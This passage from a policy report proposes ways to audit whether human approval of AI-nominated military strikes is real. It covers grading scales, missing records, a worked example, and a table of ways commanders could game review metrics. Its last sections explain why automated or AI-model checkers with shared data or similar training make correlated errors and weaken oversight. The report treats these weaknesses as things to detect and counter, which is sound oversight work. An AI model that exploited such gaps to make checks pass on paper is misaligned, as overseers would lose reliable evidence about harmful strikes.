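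Forty-six Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the strike soon after it happened, and other lawmakers sent a similar letter days later, according to Air Force Times. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a new demand for the findings. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. But the deadline would not start while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished, and giving the report to the committee would not make it public. The Senate's draft would try to compel the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Neither provision was law in early December.

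Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said in November that Iran had submitted evidence over the strike in the United States and four European countries, and that it had filed some suits and was still registering others, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). American judges usually dismiss suits over military strikes, so the US case may end before the Pentagon has to produce documents.

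If the Pentagon releases the report, the reviewer should also ask for the interviews behind it, because the report's conclusions may not match what witnesses said. In the same war, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March, and the Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect them. The Associated Press obtained the Army's unpublished review, and WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports that sworn statements in the review often contradict that conclusion. Several soldiers said they had tried and failed to get a system to defend the port against drones. For Minab, the equivalent would be statements from the analysts, the planners and the approver about what each of them checked.

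## Turning the results into a finding

The results of these tests may conflict. Approvers might catch most planted errors but rush decisions on real strikes, or they might approve almost every strike even though experts find little wrong with those approvals. Legislators and judges need a conclusion they can act on, and the force needs to know in advance what would count as failing.

### When the tests disagree

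An approval has to meet all five criteria to be substantive, so a clear failure on one outweighs good results on the others. Averaging the results would be a mistake because the tests measure different things. For example, a 90 percent catch rate in a simulator cannot make up for superiors who overrule every refusal.

Often two results conflict only because they come from different conditions, and the reviewer can find out what differed.

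| Conflicting results | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Good catch rate in the simulator, very short live reviews | Approvers took more care in the test, or briefings had prepared them for the live targets | Compare time per package in both settings, and read the briefing schedule |
| Few refusals, few unsupported approvals | Analysts send up few weak nominations | Plant errors in finished packages |
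| Good catch rate, many unsupported approvals | The live errors are of kinds that nobody planted | Sort the unsupported approvals by type and plant those types |
| Experts support nearly every approval, but outside evidence contradicts several | The packages contain false data | Trace the decisive facts to their origin |

If the conflict remains, evidence from real approvals should outweigh the simulator, where approvers know that someone may be scoring them.

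### Four grades

Company auditors also have to turn mixed evidence into a single opinion. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, requires them to decide whether the accounts are wrong or evidence is missing, and how far the problem spreads. If the problem is serious but confined to one part, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for that part. If the accounts are wrong throughout, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. If evidence is missing and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives no opinion.

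A scale for approvals can likewise distinguish a lack of proof from proof of failure, and it can limit a finding to the conditions in which the problem occurs.

| Grade | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Substantive | At the pace of the busiest hours, approvers catch most planted errors, do not clearly fail on any common type, and refuse few sound nominations. Live reviews take about as long as those in the test. Re-review and outside checks reveal no large group of bad approvals. Refusals hold. |
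| Substantive only below a stated workload | Approvers achieve all this at a slower pace that the reviewer has tested, but not at the pace of the busiest hours. |
| Formal only | Any one of these is enough: approvers miss most planted errors even with ample time; they refuse altered and sound packages at about the same rate; superiors routinely override refusals; packages routinely omit decisive evidence. |
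| Cannot be determined | Missing records, refused access or small samples prevent the reviewer from choosing another grade. |

No law defines "most" in this context. Half is a defensible minimum, because approvers who fall below it miss more wrong nominations than they stop. A legislature could reasonably demand more, especially when the target is a building and the strike can wait a day. The reviewer should reach a finding only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate lies on one side of the threshold. If the threshold is half, approvers who catch 42 of 60 planted errors would pass. Catching 14 of 20 is also 70 percent, but a test that small couldn't settle the question. The reviewer should publish the threshold before testing anyone.

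The finding should give the catch rate as well as the grade, because a unit graded "formal only" may still have stopped some bad strikes. For example, a unit that caught 30 percent of errors with unlimited time would receive that grade.

### When missing records count against the force

A force with something to hide might prefer a grade of "cannot be determined" to "formal only". It would then have a reason to lose its logs if doing so could secure the milder grade.

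American courts are fairly lenient about lost electronic records. Several federal appeals courts used to let a judge or jury assume that lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, even if the loss was due to negligence. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, a new rule ended this for electronic records in December 2015. In *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a man who accused police of excessive force asked the court to tell the jury it could make this assumption about a missing video of officers tasering him. The appeals court held that the rule allows such an instruction only after a finding that a party probably intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

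Human rights bodies expect more of governments. *Who Shall Bear This Burden* (Weaver, 2025) counts shifting the burden of proof among these bodies' successes in cases of enforced disappearance. In its July 2025 judgment on Russia's conduct in Ukraine, the European Court of Human Rights compared restrictions on independent monitors to a government's withholding of crucial documents that only it holds. The Court's *Overview of the Case-Law 2025* (2026) reports that the judges found they could draw inferences from those restrictions. Strike footage is also evidence that only the attacker holds. *Show Us the Films* (2012) notes that drones can record information that sheds light on alleged violations, but that states are reluctant to disclose it.

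A reviewer should not need proof that a record was lost intentionally before counting its absence against the force, because the reviewer is grading an approval system, not convicting anyone or awarding damages. But the reason for the loss should affect how much the reviewer infers from it.

If no rule required the record and nobody made one, its absence should not count against the unit, though the reviewer may be unable to give a grade. A unit that lost its communications, like the Patriot battery in Iraq, also has a good excuse. If a rule or a preservation order covered the record and the force carelessly lost it, the reviewer should treat anything the record might have shown in the unit's favour as unproved, and should not give either substantive grade if it depends on that point. If officials deliberately deleted the record, or refuse to show it to a reviewer with the right clearance,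 the reviewer can assume the least favourable reading that fits the other evidence.

Before drawing that inference, the reviewer should follow the steps that IAASA prescribes when managers obstruct an audit. The auditor asks the managers to remove the restriction, reports a refusal to the people who oversee them, and looks for the same evidence elsewhere. An American inspector general could report the refusal to Congress.

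Suppose a reviewer draws 300 approvals at random, but the packages for 30 of them are missing. Experts find that 12 of the other 270 approvals were unsupported. The share of unsupported approvals in the full sample is 4 percent if all 30 approvals with missing packages were supported, and 14 percent if none were. The reviewer should report that range if the packages were lost innocently, but should use 14 percent if someone destroyed them to obstruct the review.

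### One strike or the whole system

A finding about one strike concerns whether the approver could and did judge the evidence on that target. It does not establish how reliably the system's approvers do so, and a finding about their overall reliability does not establish that an approver could and did judge the evidence in a particular strike.

In two cases decided in January 2025, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Greece had systematically sent migrants back to Turkey without due process, but it still required evidence of each applicant's own case. A Turkish applicant won because there was convincing evidence of the applicant's own expulsion, while an Afghan minor lost because there was not even initial evidence that the minor had been in Greece. To find that a practice exists, the court instead requires similar breaches that are "sufficiently numerous and inter-connected"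 to form a pattern, and official tolerance of them. It does not have to rule on each incident.

Even in a system that deserves the grade "formal only", an approver may have spent an hour on one package, phoned the analyst and made a substantive decision. Conversely, the target package for the school in Minab might be enough to show that its approver lacked essential information, but it could not justify a grade for Central Command's other approvals that day.

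The best evidence about a single strike is its own records and the approver's decisions on weaker packages from the same period. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, similarly argues that in war crimes trials the damage an attack caused can rarely prove guilt by itself, and that courts should also consider the commander's precautions, pattern of conduct and response to earlier suspected violations. The International Criminal Court's rules on unlawful attacks generally require intent or knowledge, so a finding that an approval was not substantive does not establish a war crime.

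### A worked example

Suppose a unit with 12 approvers handles 10,000 nominations in ten days. The median review takes 70 seconds, and approvers refuse 100 nominations (1 percent). In a simulator, they catch 42 of 60 planted errors (70 percent) with four minutes per package, and 21 of another 60 (35 percent) at their operational pace. They refuse few sound nominations at either speed. Experts then judge 300 randomly chosen approvals afresh and find 12 (4 percent) unsupported. The records are complete, and superiors have upheld the refusals.

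The median review time of 70 seconds is a warning sign. If the packages resemble the earlier example, which took a very fast reader two minutes, approvers could not have taken in the evidence from the file in at least half of their reviews, though they may have learned some of it in briefings.

The refusal rate means little without the results of the re-review. If 4 percent of the 9,900 approvals were unsupported, about 396 unsupported nominations got through. If all 100 refusals were justified, approvers caught at most 100 of 496 unsupported nominations, or about 20 percent. Allowing for sampling error in the re-review, that maximum lies between roughly 13 and 30 percent.

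This is lower than the 35 percent in the simulator. Approvers may have tried harder in the test, or the live errors may have been harder to spot. The experts may also have been too strict. If 6 of their 12 findings were mistaken, the maximum rises to about 34 percent, and the two results nearly agree. Whichever explanation is right, approvers working at operational pace probably miss most wrong nominations.

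The simulator results fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The interval is 57 to 80 percent with four minutes for each package, and 24 to 48 percent at operational pace. The right grade is therefore "substantive only below a stated workload", and the workload is 15 nominations an hour for each approver, the fastest pace at which they passed. The reviewer could write:

> Each of the unit's approvers can give substantive approval to up to 15 nominations an hour. Half of their reviews took 70 seconds or less, a pace of more than 50 an hour. At that pace, they missed about two thirds of planted errors. The approval system does not meet the standard. In about 4 percent of the unit's approvals (range 2 to 7 percent), the target package lacked sufficient evidence. This finding does not establish whether any individual strike was lawful.

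At four minutes each, 1,000 nominations a day would take 67 hours. Twelve approvers on eight-hour shifts have 96 hours between them, so the unit might be able to meet the limit by relieving them of other duties.

The real limit may be higher than 15 an hour, because nobody has tested a pace between 15 and 50. The re-review did not separate fast approvals from slow ones, and if both were unsupported equally often, the unit would need more than extra time. The figures also don't measure how many strikes hit the wrong target, which could only be determined from outside evidence.

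The grade also depends on how many people took the test. If only four approvers had given the same 60 answers at each speed, the intervals might widen to about 50 to 84 percent and 20 to 55 percent. Both intervals would then include the threshold, and the reviewer would have to report that the grade cannot be determined.

### How a force can game the measures

Once commanders know what a reviewer measures, they may improve that measure without improving the approvals. Nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana did something similar on a monthly test with a pass mark of 90 percent. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) reports that leaders in some cases decided promotions by the scores alone, so officers felt they needed 100 percent. Some shared answers by phone. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who headed the command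 responsible for the missiles, said none of the officers had needed the shared answers to pass.

Investigators discovered the cheating by accident, when they searched three officers' phones in a drug inquiry. The phones held signs of cheating from as early as November 2011, more than two years before the briefing. The investigators wrote that leaders had pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for officers who might fall short, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* reports that the Air Force kept the 90 percent pass mark but began recording only whether an officer had passed. The Air Force also put more weight on evaluations in the field.

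Strike reviewers need the unit's exact catch rate, but commanders do not need each approver's score, and nobody's promotion should depend on those scores.

Tests can also leak. In August 2012, a month after a security breach at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, an inspector looking in a patrol vehicle found a copy of the test the guards were due to take the next day. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that copies with the answers had reached many of the people due to be tested. Inspectors had asked the plant's contractor to check the test for accuracy, partly because federal officials on site often lacked the knowledge to check it themselves. This meant the contractor was reviewing a test of its own performance. Supervisors at the guard company then passed the questions on as a training aid.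 They denied any intent to cheat, but the Inspector General doubted them.

There had been earlier leaks at Y-12. POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New* quotes a 2004 finding that two guards had seen computer simulations of all four attack scenarios shortly before an exercise. In earlier years, guards had learned which building and wall the mock attackers would choose.

| Measure | How a force could game it | Countermeasure |
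|---|---|---|
| Review time | Lock the "approve" button for two minutes while approvers do something else | See whether longer packages take longer and whether the catch rate has improved |
| Refusal rate | Refuse a few sound nominations, or submit hopeless ones for approvers to refuse | Have experts re-decide refusals, and see whether staff resubmit the same package unchanged |
| Written reasons | Paste stock text, or have a language model write the reasons | Ask readers to match reasons to packages, and compare the reasons with the files opened |
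| Planted errors | Rehearse the errors from last year's test | Have outsiders invent new errors, and compare catch rates on old and new ones |
| Blind re-review | Keep doubts out of the package so that experts never see them | Search chats and other databases for doubts about the sampled targets |

A forced wait may do some good, because it removes the advantage of clicking quickly. But if the median approval time rises from 70 seconds to 123, and most approvals come within five seconds of the button unlocking, approvers are probably just waiting. The command should have to show that approvers also catch more errors.

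Reviewers should never set a target for refusals. The unit in the worked example could raise its refusal rate from 1 to 5 percent by turning down 400 sound nominations and approving them the next day. Testers can detect rehearsal more easily if they mix old errors with new ones. If approvers catch 90 percent of the errors used in earlier tests and 45 percent of the new ones, only the 45 percent should count towards the grade.

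### Can a force afford the time?

Commanders who face fast enemies can object that a missile launcher may fire or disappear while an approver is still reading. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, largely agrees, arguing that armed forces cannot keep their current model of oversight and also get the full benefit of AI targeting. But its figure of 86 seconds per decision assumes a single approver, and three working at the same time would each have more than four minutes per decision.

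The objection is strongest for launchers and weakest for buildings such as the school in Minab. AI also saves time earlier in the process, and a force could use some of that time for checking. CSET suggests that AI tools could allow the US military to reconsider the 72-hour cycle it uses to plan each day's air sorties. Four minutes for an approver is a small delay compared with a saving of hours.

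A force could support its objection with a log of the targets it lost while waiting for approval and what those targets did next. If launchers often escaped and later fired, the delay did harm, and the force would have a good case for a faster procedure for launchers, but not for rushing the process of approving strikes on buildings.

### Should outcomes matter more than human judgment?

Software may well identify some kinds of target more accurately than approvers do, but an approver can still catch some of its mistakes. Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations, 20 of them wrong, and an approver working alone would have made 100 mistakes. If the approver can only refuse nominations, and refuses seven of the 20 wrong ones, 13 get through instead of 20. Insisting on human judgment could still lead to more deaths, and whether it is worth the delay depends on how many sound nominations the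 approver also refuses, and on whether analysts become careless because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

Outcomes are a poor substitute for examining decisions. Forces often do not know the outcomes of their strikes, as Admiral Cooper's answer about strikes outside Minab showed, and legality depends on the decision to attack, not its result, as Corn explains. Outcomes still matter, so a review has to compare packages with outside evidence.

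Independent investigators could test the objection by taking a random sample of nominations, including refused ones, and establishing what each target was. They would then compare the error rate among all nominations with the rate among those that approvers accepted. If the two rates were the same, the human check would be adding only delay. The force would have a good reason to redesign or drop it, but could no longer cite it as evidence that human judgment controls its strikes.

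### Can software do the checking?

Software can compare the date of every image in 1,000 packages, probably better than people, who get tired. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after Minab may be useful for that reason. The essay in War on the Rocks proposes going further by using AI as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation as it appears.

A second automated check is not independent if it uses the same data. Suppose 100 nominations are wrong, 60 because of outdated database entries and 40 because the software misread good evidence. The first check catches 32 of the 40 misreadings, and the second catches six of the remaining eight. Neither can catch the other 60 errors, because both checks rely on the outdated entries, so 62 wrong nominations get through. An evaluator would expect only four to get through if each check had caught 80 percent of misreadings in trials and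 the evaluator assumed that rate applied to every kind of error.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes the same problem in software development. If one AI system writes code and another reviews it without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself.

Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting differs from targeting, and at least one of the models, GPT-4o, was old. But newer models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models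 make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped most among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Human approvers who read the same database have the same weakness, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy showed. To compare them fairly, testers should give approvers and software the same altered packages and record which errors each catches, alone and together. Some packages should contain errors that only a newer image or another outside source could reveal. If the software catches everything the approvers catch and more, without many false alarms, it should take over that part of the check.

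Approvers could then spend their time on questions that testers cannot score, such as whether killing a commander is worth the collapse of ceasefire talks. Testers can plant a wrong building and count who notices, but a judgment like that has no agreed answer to check against. British targeting doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, has a legal adviser consider whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether it should.
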